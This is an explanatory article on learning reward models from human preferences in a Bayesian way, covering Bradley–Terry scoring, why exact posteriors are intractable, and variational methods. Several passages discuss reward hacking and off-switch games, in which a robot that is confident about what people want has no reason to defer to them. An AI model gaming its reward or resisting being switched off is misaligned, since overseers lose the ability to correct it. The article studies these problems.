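# Approximate Bayesian inference over large neural networks and tractable ways to learn rewards from preferences

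## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to learn one in a Bayesian way?

A reward model is a neural network trained to give higher numerical scores to the behaviours or texts that people prefer. Developers use reward models when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in training large language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

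Ordinary training produces one network and one score per item. A Bayesian treatment would keep a probability distribution over the networks that could plausibly have produced the recorded choices, so that each score comes with a measure of how uncertain it is given the comparisons. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it or set up the learning problem to make the calculation easy or unnecessary.

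### Scores from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It works best when someone can state the reward exactly, as with the score in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where nobody can. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which one. A system trained on a simple substitute often scores well on it without doing what people wanted. However, someone who can't write the function can usually watch two attempts and pick the better one.

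Their method relies on that ability. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the agent trained against the network's current estimate. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the agent a backflip, a task for which it is hard to imagine writing a reward by hand. But each comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, so a reward model may need thousands of them.

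Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the choices arise. Most RLHF systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of item A, and A ≻ B for "a person picks A over B". Then

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ, or sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that a person picks A is σ(1), or about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

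*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula with a simple model of choice. Each time a person compares two items, their liking for each equals its score plus random noise from a fixed bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), and they pick the one they like more. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives σ.

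Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Let A₁ be the item the person picked in the first comparison and B₁ the one they passed over, and so on for n comparisons. The training loss is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(Aᵢ) − r(Bᵢ)).

In the example, a person who picks A adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss, and a person who picks B adds −log 0.27, about 1.31. The less likely choice also has a larger effect on the scores, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.73 for B and 0.27 for A. If 73 out of 100 people pick A, the slopes sum to zero at a gap of almost exactly 1.

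Suppose instead that three people see the pair and all three pick A. The loss now keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap is best, and only some outside restraint keeps the gap from growing without limit. Three votes are weak evidence for near-certainty, but the loss alone doesn't account for that. Christiano and colleagues added one restraint by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes however obvious the choice is. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and changes the 0.73 above to 0.71.

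### What comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both scores in the example still gives σ(101.2 − 100.2) = 0.73. With language models, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore need not mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

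This is an example of partial identifiability, the term *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses when several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. Whether this does harm depends on how the reward function is used. An additive constant doesn't affect the choice of behaviour, because it changes the reward of every option by the same amount. Similarly, for agents acting over time, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that the choice probabilities determine the total reward of each course of action up to a constant, and therefore the best policy, provided that the person judging can see everything that happened.

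The constant can badly distort estimates of uncertainty. Suppose two networks make identical predictions about every comparison, but one scores every answer 5 points higher than the other. The standard deviation between their scores is about 3.5 on every answer, even though no comparison data could distinguish them. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, adds a term to the loss that keeps scores near zero.

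The size of the gaps between rewards also depends on an assumption about noise. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a toy case in which a robot learns how much butter a person likes in risotto from noise-free comparisons of recipes. These comparisons reveal the order of the recipes but not how much better one is than another. The Bradley–Terry model can infer the size of a gap from how often people choose the option with the lower reward, but only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

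### Bayes' rule for a reward network

Partial identifiability would remain with infinite data. Real datasets are finite, which leaves far more room: many weight settings that fit the recorded comparisons about equally well give different answers on new ones. Bayesian statistics handles this by spreading probability over the settings. Write w for a full setting of the weights and D for the recorded comparisons. Bayes' rule is

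p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

- The prior, p(w), is the probability given to each weight setting before any data. A common choice is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero, which favours small weights.
- The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the recorded choices if w were correct. Under Bradley–Terry it is the product of σ(r(Aᵢ) − r(Bᵢ)) over all the comparisons, with the scores computed by the network with weights w.
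- The evidence, p(D), is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior. It makes the probabilities add up to one.
- The posterior, p(w | D), is the probability of each weight setting once the data are in.

To predict a new comparison, one averages the predictions of all the settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

p(A ≻ B | D) = ∫ σ(r_w(A) − r_w(B)) p(w | D) dw.

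Suppose there are only three possible networks, each with a prior probability of one third. The first scores A one point above B, the second scores them equally, and the third scores B one point above A. A person picks A. The likelihoods of that choice under the three networks are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, and the evidence is their average, 0.50. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior and dividing by the evidence gives posterior probabilities of about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. After this one choice, the predictive probability that the next person also picks A is 0.49 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.27, or about 0.57, compared with 0.73 from the best-fitting network alone.

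Critics of Bayesian methods attack the prior most. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, concede that it is very hard to say before training which weights are plausible, since no individual weight has a meaning a person could have an opinion about. They reply that every learning method favours some solutions over others, and that Bayesian methods at least make this preference explicit. For instance, the common practice of penalising large weights during training amounts to assuming a Gaussian prior. This is a fair defence of having a prior, but it gives little reason to trust any particular one, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the choice of prior as under-examined.

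### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A prediction of 50% can mean two different things. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Suppose a reward model trained only on comparisons of news summaries has to score two drafts of a legal contract. Lawyers might agree at once about which is better, but the model could still predict 50% because it has seen no comparisons of contracts. A few hundred such comparisons would remove much of its uncertainty.

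Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the answers themselves, so collecting more answers of the same kind does not remove it. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show a pair of summaries on which 22 people split 11 to 11. Asking another thousand people would measure the split more precisely but would not make the next person's choice any easier to predict.

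Such splits are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers, and found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other takes 53 to say that it depends on the person. People differ over which they prefer, and neither side is mistaken. The researchers traced more than 75% of the disagreements to influences such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request.

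The posterior lets us measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. We can measure uncertainty about a choice by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions is the aleatoric part of the predictive distribution's entropy. The remainder is the epistemic part, which comes from differences between the networks' predictions. If every plausible network scores A and B equally, the prediction is 50% and the whole bit is aleatoric. If half of the probability lies on networks that put A four points ahead and half on networks that put B four points ahead, the prediction is again 50%. But each network gives a probability of 98% to the option it scores higher, which has an entropy of only 0.13 bits, so the other 0.87 bits are epistemic. One more answer to this comparison would remove most of that epistemic uncertainty.

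Under the Bradley–Terry model, each item has a fixed reward, and all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the coin toss that σ describes. Divided opinion can therefore show up only as a small gap between scores, as Fang and colleagues note, and two equally bland answers also produce a small gap. If six people out of ten pick A, the fitted gap should be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But many developers first reduce the ten votes to a single majority label, so the loss treats the pair as if everyone had picked A. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave divided pairs gaps much like those for pairs on which people agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this.

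The boundary between the two kinds also depends on what information the model receives, so Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention. For a reward model that receives only the two necklace answers, readers' disagreement is irreducible. If the model also receives each reader's past choices, some of that disagreement becomes uncertainty about the individual reader, which more data could reduce.

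### Calibration

Stated probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Of all the comparisons where a model assigns 0.73 to its prediction, about 73% should go the predicted way. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The predictions are sorted into bins, and the error is the average absolute difference between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to its predictions on 60 comparisons and is right on 36, then assigns 0.9 on another 40 and is right on 30. The first bin has no error, the second is off by 0.15, and the expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

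The order of the two answers in a preference pair is arbitrary, so the evaluation in *RewardUQ* includes every comparison in both orders. A model that always predicts 0.5 then has a calibration error of exactly zero, even though it is useless. The error is also an average over the comparisons the evaluators collected, so a low value gives little assurance about unusual items, which a system searching for high scores tends to find.

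### What a posterior over rewards would be for

Researchers want estimates of reward uncertainty for three purposes. First, they can help choose which comparison to ask a person for next, so that each answer is as informative as possible. Second, they can be used to lower the scores of items far from the training data, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) does this to limit reward overoptimisation, where pushing the learned score higher makes the true reward fall. Third, they can give a system a reason to hand a decision back to people when it is uncertain what they want.

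*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, uses game theory to make the case for handing decisions back to a person. It considers a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average, because a rational person allows it in the good case and stops it in the bad one. If the robot were certain the action was worth +10, asking would gain nothing.

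The result depends heavily on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Benavoli and colleagues reached a matching conclusion for a robot that learns the person's utility from pairwise choices, which will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about that utility. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the more everyday example of a system managing a computer network, which should explain the trade-off and ask when it is unsure whether the operator would approve a change of route.

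Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recall the standard result that an agent that simply maximises expected reward, and cannot learn more about the reward, behaves exactly as if the average reward under its posterior were the true one. Uncertainty affects behaviour only if the system can gather information, by asking for a comparison or deferring to a person, or if its designers make it cautious, for example by subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores.

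Ordinary training searches for one weight setting that makes the loss small, usually with a penalty on large weights, and discards all the others, including those that fit the comparisons almost as well. In Bayesian terms, this reduces the posterior to a single point. In its account of Bradley–Terry training, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) says this "offers no mechanism to capture uncertainty". The network still outputs a score for every item, including both the news summary and the legal contract, but there is no uncertainty estimate to subtract from it.

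## Why can the exact posterior over a large network not be computed?

Even for a very large network, the likelihood and prior of any one setting of the weights are easy to compute. The likelihood takes one pass through the recorded comparisons, and the prior is a short formula. Their product is the posterior probability of that setting, up to a constant that is the same for every setting. The hard parts are computing that constant, storing a distribution over billions of weights, and dealing with the distribution's shape. When the data are people's behaviour instead of their comparisons, even the likelihood of one setting takes a lot of computation.

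### The integral over all the weights

The constant is the evidence, the likelihood averaged over the whole prior:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

With three candidate networks, this was an average of three numbers. For a real network, it is an integral over all the weights, and Jospin and colleagues identify this integral as the main reason standard methods fail.

Some integrals of this kind can be solved exactly. Suppose people gave each item a numerical rating with Gaussian noise, and the score were a weighted sum of the item's features. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the posterior would also be Gaussian, and a standard formula would give its mean and covariance. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family.

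Preference learning with a neural network breaks both conditions. The data are choices, so the likelihood is a product of logistic curves σ, and a Gaussian multiplied by a logistic curve is no longer a Gaussian. Take a model with one weight w, where A scores w points above B, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If one person picks A, the evidence is exactly one half, because σ(w) and σ(−w) add to 1. If two people pick A, the evidence is the integral of σ(w)² over the prior, which has no known closed form. The network also multiplies the weights of successive layers together and applies a nonlinear function in between, so the score is not linear in the weights.

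With a single weight, the lack of a formula for the integral hardly matters, because a computer can evaluate the integrand at ten points and add up the results. With ten points per weight, a grid over two weights has 100 points, and a grid over 100 weights, which is still a tiny network, has 10^100. A machine that evaluated 10^18 points per second would need 10^82 seconds to cover the larger grid, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

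Drawing settings at random from the prior avoids the grid, but almost every draw adds almost nothing to the average likelihood. With 1,000 comparisons, a network that gives every recorded choice a probability of 0.5 has a likelihood of about 10^−301. A network that gives each choice a probability of 0.73 has a likelihood of about 10^−137, which is 10^164 times larger. The average therefore depends on settings that random draws will practically never hit.

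Sampling methods avoid computing the evidence. They build a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. They accept or reject each proposed step using the ratio of the posterior at the new setting to the posterior at the old one, and the evidence cancels in this ratio. A long enough walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so averaging the predictions over the walk approximates the predictive distribution.

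The walk may have to be very long. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the usual reference method, can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data to produce one sample (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*). Samplers that need less computation have improved a lot since then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training, once the chain has a good starting point. They report successes on image networks with 11 to 73 million weights, and on 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. But they concede that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners, and that nobody can guarantee that a chain has run long enough on a high-dimensional network. Sampling in practice is therefore an approximation too.

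### Storing a simple stand-in

Even a Gaussian that only roughly matches the posterior over d weights needs a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which describes how much each weight varies and how each pair of weights varies together. The matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. For 7 billion weights, a modest size for a language model, that is about 2.5 × 10^19 entries, which take up about 98 exabytes (98 billion gigabytes) at 4 bytes each.

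Storing the covariance matrix would take about 250 terabytes even for the image network at the lower end of Sommer and Rügamer's list, which has 11.2 million weights. The standard way to draw a weight setting from a Gaussian also starts by factorising this matrix, which takes about d³/3 arithmetic operations for d weights. For 7 billion weights, this would take a computer doing 10^18 operations per second about 3,600 years.

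Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, one variance per weight, reduces storage to 28 gigabytes, as much as the network itself takes. However, the approximation then omits all correlations between weights.

One could instead store a set of sampled networks. A hundred copies of a 7-billion-weight network take 2.8 terabytes, which is manageable, but every prediction then needs a pass through every copy. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that current sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation to run as a single one, and they consider this the main practical bottleneck once sampling works well. This would be a particular problem in RLHF, where the reward model has to score many answers while the language model trains.

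### Many weight settings, one function

The posterior over a neural network also has an awkward shape, partly because many weight settings compute the same function. In a layer of 64 units, each unit combines its inputs using one set of weights and passes on the result through another. Swapping two units along with all their weights doesn't change the total that the next layer receives. The units can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 1.3 × 10^89, which all give identical outputs and have equal probability under a Gaussian prior that treats all the weights alike. If the units all differ from one another, each peak in the posterior therefore has that many copies. Ten such layers would give about 10^891 copies.

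These copies have no effect on predictions. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, considers a posterior spread evenly over all the orderings of one network, where the weights vary but the prediction stays the same.

The copies cause trouble for any method that summarises the posterior by an average of the weights, because the average of two copies can be a different function. Suppose a layer has two units, and each multiplies a positive input x by its incoming weight and then by its outgoing weight. If the first unit has weights 2 and 3 and the second has weights 5 and 1, the output is 6x + 5x = 11x. Swapping the units also gives 11x. Averaging the two settings gives both units the weights 3.5 and 2, and the output becomes 14x.

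Other symmetries are continuous. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the network's output. Here a Gaussian prior helps by favouring balanced weights, which have a smaller sum of squares. Weights of 2 and 2 give a sum of 8, for example, while the equivalent weights of 4 and 1 give 17. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show that the most probable settings are balanced in this way in general.

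The prior can't remove the flat directions that come from spare units. Suppose one unit with weights 2 and 2 is enough for the task, and the network has two units available. One can take weights 1 and 1 and contribute x, while the other takes weights of about 1.73 and 1.73 and contributes 3x. The total is still 4x, and the squares of the weights add up to 8 as before. Any other split works just as well, so the posterior has a continuous ridge of equally probable settings. Rügamer proves, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, that this uncertainty about the weights remains even when unlimited data have determined the function. Kobialka and colleagues use a local approximation to reach a similar result for deeper networks, where the posterior is as wide as the prior along directions that leave the likelihood unchanged.

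Comparisons don't determine the additive constant in a reward model's scores, so the likelihood is flat in that direction, even though changing the constant changes every score. If the prior standard deviation on that constant is 5, every score keeps a standard deviation of at least 5, however many comparisons people make. The constant cancels in the difference between two scores, which is a good reason to measure uncertainty on that difference and not on each score.

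For predictions, a method needs to reach any regions of the posterior whose networks disagree about new items. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by running several long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains from different starting points and comparing them with a statistic that is close to 1 when one chain varies as much as all the chains together. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and for 98% on a set of film reviews. The statistic was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling from different places in weight space while making much the same range of predictions.

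Izmailov and colleagues also plotted a two-dimensional slice of the posterior through three samples from a single chain. The samples appeared to sit on three isolated peaks. A chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so the peaks probably connect through other dimensions. They conclude that a Gaussian fitted to one peak would miss many good solutions.

Predictions therefore seem to require far fewer than 64! regions. When Kobialka and colleagues added chains one by one, the quality of the combined predictions levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a small fully connected network and for one that classifies pictures of clothes. But both networks are far smaller than a language model, and chains can agree even if they have all missed a region.

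### Learning rewards from behaviour

The problems so far affect Bayesian inference over any large neural network. Learning a reward can add another, depending on what the data are.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward by watching someone act. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Bayesian version because behaviour rarely singles out one reward. An expert who keeps returning to one place may value that place, or may value somewhere it tends to lead. They assume that in situation s the expert picks action a with probability

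P(a | s) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b)).

Q*(s, a) is the total future reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. α sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. With two actions, the formula reduces to σ applied to α times the difference between their Q* values, which is the Bradley–Terry model with Q* in place of the score.

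The difference in computation is very large because Q* depends on the rewards in every situation the expert might reach and on the best way of reaching them. Computing it for one candidate reward means solving the whole decision problem, and a sampler has to do this at every step. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by changing the candidate reward only slightly each time and starting from the best plan for the previous one, which usually needs only small changes.

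The computing time still grows quickly. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed PolicyWalk on small grids that an agent crosses square by square. They measured the time per effective sample, which adjusts for the similarity between successive samples. It was 0.86 seconds on a grid of 9 squares, 9 seconds on 36 squares and 246 seconds on 144.

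ValueWalk proposes values of Q* and works backwards to the reward, which is much easier than computing Q* from a reward. If an action is worth 10 in total, the best option afterwards is worth 8, and future reward counts for 0.9 of present reward, then the immediate reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample on the largest grid. Part of the speedup came from a better sampler, since PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 18 seconds there. On simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk still needed 2 to 19 hours of training, against 1 to 5 minutes for a variational method.

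Planning also takes longer on harder tasks. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that learning optimal values for control from images can take several hours or even days. At five hours each, planning for 100,000 candidate rewards would take 57 years. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to scale the Bayesian approach to larger problems with a variational method. It places a Gaussian distribution on the values, but finds that the likelihood of the expert's choices still has no known formula.

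### Learning rewards from comparisons

Learning from comparisons removes the need to plan, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood of a candidate reward can be computed by adding up its rewards along each of the two recorded attempts and applying σ to the difference. This also needs no access to the environment. By using comparisons and confining the inference to the network's last layer, Brown and colleagues were able to sample rewards on a laptop. When the comparisons are between a language model's answers, the reward model gives each text one score, so there are no rewards to add up.

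The integral, the storage and the shape of the posterior are still obstacles. Evaluating the likelihood takes less computation than planning, but still a lot. For a reward model trained on 50,000 pairs of answers, it requires scoring 100,000 texts for each candidate setting of the weights.

The system needs even more computation if it uses its uncertainty to choose questions. In the active-learning procedure that Jospin and colleagues describe, the system draws weight settings from the posterior, finds the unlabelled item on which their predictions vary most, and asks a person about it. The answer changes the posterior, so the system has to draw new weight settings before the next question.

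Updating the posterior on new data is easy with a short list of candidates, because the old posterior serves as the new prior. The three networks in the earlier example had posterior probabilities of about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 after one person picked A. If a second person picks B, multiplying these by 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 and rescaling gives about 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31. With a large network, the old posterior is itself an approximation. Reusing it as the prior carries its errors into the next update, and starting again from all the data repeats the full computation.

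*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives timings for active learning from demonstrations in small test environments. Choosing the next question took about 6 seconds, and drawing 200 fresh samples of the reward took about 20 seconds. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per answer, so even in environments this small a person would spend most of the time waiting. Asking 100 questions at a time would cut the number of updates a hundredfold, but then the first answer couldn't influence the choice of the other 99 questions.

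## How does variational inference over weights work?

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians in which each weight varies independently. Gradient descent finds this member by adjusting the distribution's parameters, here a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, so inference becomes a training run. The difficulty is measuring how close the approximation is to a posterior that nobody can compute.

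### The evidence lower bound

Write q(w) for the stand-in. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)],

where E_q is the average over weight settings drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule splits the log of the posterior into log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D), and substituting this gives

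KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = KL(q ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D).

The last term contains the evidence, the integral that blocks exact inference. It is a single fixed number that depends on neither w nor q. It therefore adds the same amount to the divergence of every candidate, and the search can ignore it. The other two terms, with their signs reversed, form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)).

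Rearranging shows that log p(D) equals the ELBO plus the divergence from q to the posterior. A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence, hence its name. Raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The first term of the ELBO measures fit to the data. For a reward model, it is the sum of log σ(r(Aᵢ) − r(Bᵢ)) over the comparisons, averaged over networks drawn from q. Maximizing this term alone would put all the probability on the best-fitting network. The second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. The fit term grows with the number of comparisons and the penalty does not, so the data gradually outweigh the prior.

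The three candidate networks from earlier, which give the recorded choice probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, show the trade-off.

| Stand-in | Fit to the data | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third on each network (the prior) | −0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Everything on the best-fitting network | −0.31 | 1.10 | −1.41 |
| The exact posterior (0.49, 0.33, 0.18) | −0.62 | 0.07 | −0.69 |

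The log evidence is log 0.50, or −0.69, and only the exact posterior has an ELBO that high. Putting all the probability on the best-fitting network gives the lowest ELBO, because one choice is too little data to justify that certainty. For a real network, the evidence is unknown, so the ELBO can be used to rank approximations but not to measure how far the best one is from the posterior.

The fit term is still an average over all the weights, and Graves conceded in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) that replacing one intractable integral with another may seem perverse. But sampling from q is easy, whereas sampling from the posterior is very hard. This is also why the divergence averages over q and not over the posterior, although that choice tends to make q too narrow.

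### One training step with a mean-field Gaussian

The simplest common family is the mean-field Gaussian. Each weight has a mean m and a width s (its standard deviation), and the weights vary independently. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with width s₀, the KL penalty has an exact formula, a sum over the weights of

log(s₀/s) + (m² + s² − s₀²) / (2s₀²).

The fit term has no formula, so training estimates it by sampling. One step goes as follows:

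1. Draw a random number ε for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1, and set w = m + s × ε.
2. Run the network with these weights on the data and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each weight, as in ordinary training.
3. Use g as the gradient for the mean, because a small increase in m raises w by the same amount. Use g × ε as the gradient for the width, because a small increase in s raises w by ε times that amount.
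4. Add the gradients of the KL penalty, which are m/s₀² for the mean and s/s₀² − 1/s for the width.
5. Move m and s a small distance against their gradients.

Step 1 is the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on m or s. Ordinary arithmetic then combines ε with m and s to give the sampled weight, so the gradient can pass through to m and s.

In the one-weight model from earlier, A scores w points above B, and the prior has width 1. Suppose a person picks A. Training starts from the prior, with m = 0 and s = 1, so the KL gradients are zero. If ε is 1, then w is 1, the model gives the choice a probability of 0.73, and g is −0.27. With a step size of 0.1, the mean rises to 0.027 and the width to 1.027. If ε is −1 instead, g is −0.73, so the mean rises to 0.073 and the width falls to 0.927. Over many draws, the mean settles near 0.41 and the width near 0.91.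 A grid calculation of the exact posterior gives almost the same mean and standard deviation.

With a large dataset, each step uses only a batch of the data, so Graves divides the KL penalty by the number of batches to count it once per pass through the dataset. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, found it better to put just over half of the penalty on the first batch of each pass, then half as much on each batch as on the one before. They also write the width as log(1 + e^ρ) and update ρ, which keeps the width positive.

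After training, one draws several weight settings from q and averages their predictions to estimate the predictive distribution. The differences between these predictions indicate the epistemic uncertainty. Setting every weight to its mean and running the network once takes less computation but loses this uncertainty estimate.

### From speech recognition to Bayes by Backprop

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed variational inference for neural networks in 1993, but hardly anyone used it for the next eighteen years. In 2011, Graves attributed this to the search for exact formulas for the term that measures how well the network fits the data. Such formulas exist only for very simple networks, so he estimated the term by sampling instead. He tested the method on a speech-sound recognition network with 139,536 weights. Learning the mean and width of a distribution for each weight reduced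 the error rate from 27.1% with ordinary training to 23.8%. However, training took 384 passes through the data instead of 44, and the error curves were much noisier.

Graves approximated the curvature with the squared gradient when updating the widths. Blundell and colleagues' method, Bayes by Backprop, avoids that approximation by using the reparameterisation trick, which also works with non-Gaussian priors. In one experiment, an agent had to decide whether to eat mushrooms, some of them poisonous. For each decision it drew weights from q and acted on their predictions, so its uncertainty led it to explore from the start, and it soon chose almost perfectly. An agent with an ordinary network that always took the option it predicted to be best ate none of the first 1,000 or so mushrooms.

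On handwritten digits, results depended heavily on the prior. With a plain Gaussian prior, the error rose from 1.82% to 2.04% as the network grew from 500,000 to 2.4 million weights, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training. A prior that mixed a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one cut the largest network's error to 1.32%, about the same as dropout's 1.36%, but each training step took about twice as long as with dropout.

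Bayes by Backprop did not scale well to larger networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, give two basic reasons: the number of parameters doubles, and sampling the weights adds noise to the gradients. The noise can be large. In the one-weight example, the two draws gave width gradients of −0.27 and +0.73, while the average over all draws is only about 0.2. In a large network, each weight's gradient also varies with the random changes to all the other weights. Other researchers have blamed poor priors or the relative weight of the two terms in the ELBO, and some theorists questioned whether the approach could succeed at all. Shen and colleagues ran Bayes by Backprop on a network with 272,000 weights that classified small photographs. It reached 91.1% accuracy, against 91.9% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They chose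 a small problem because the method is difficult to apply to larger ones.

### Dropout as a variational method

Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that this procedure already approximates variational inference, with a different approximating family.

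In dropout variational inference, a draw from the approximate posterior q takes a fixed weight matrix and sets random columns of it to zero, which switches off the units that feed those columns. Suppose the network keeps a unit with probability 0.5, and the unit's outgoing weights are 4 and −2. Each draw gives either 4 and −2 or two zeros. The weights leaving one unit therefore vary together, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent.

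The ELBO for this family closely matches the usual dropout training loss. The ordinary loss, computed with a random set of units switched off for each example, is a one-sample estimate of the fit term. The KL penalty is approximately weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Strictly, Gal and Ghahramani derive the match for a deep Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions built up in layers) that the network approximates.

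Monte Carlo dropout keeps randomly switching off units when the network makes predictions. One runs the same input through the network many times, then takes the average output as the prediction and the variation as the uncertainty. This needs no extra parameters or retraining. Gal and Ghahramani tested it on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and asked for a prediction far beyond the range of the data. The ordinary dropout network gave a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave a senseless value, but with large uncertainty.

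Monte Carlo dropout learns the weights but usually not how much they vary. In the example, the weight of 4 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The ratio between the two depends only on the dropout rate, so more data does not change it if the rate is fixed. Shen and colleagues therefore do not count the method as a direct optimisation of the ELBO. It also requires a network trained with dropout, and their GPT-2 language models were pretrained without it.

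### IVON

The method that Shen and colleagues introduced is an optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It updates the widths through the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as a weight moves, and not by gradient descent. The reason comes from the width's gradient. For a Gaussian, the average of g × ε equals s times the average curvature H. Adding the gradient of the KL penalty and setting the total to zero gives

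1/s² = H + 1/s₀².

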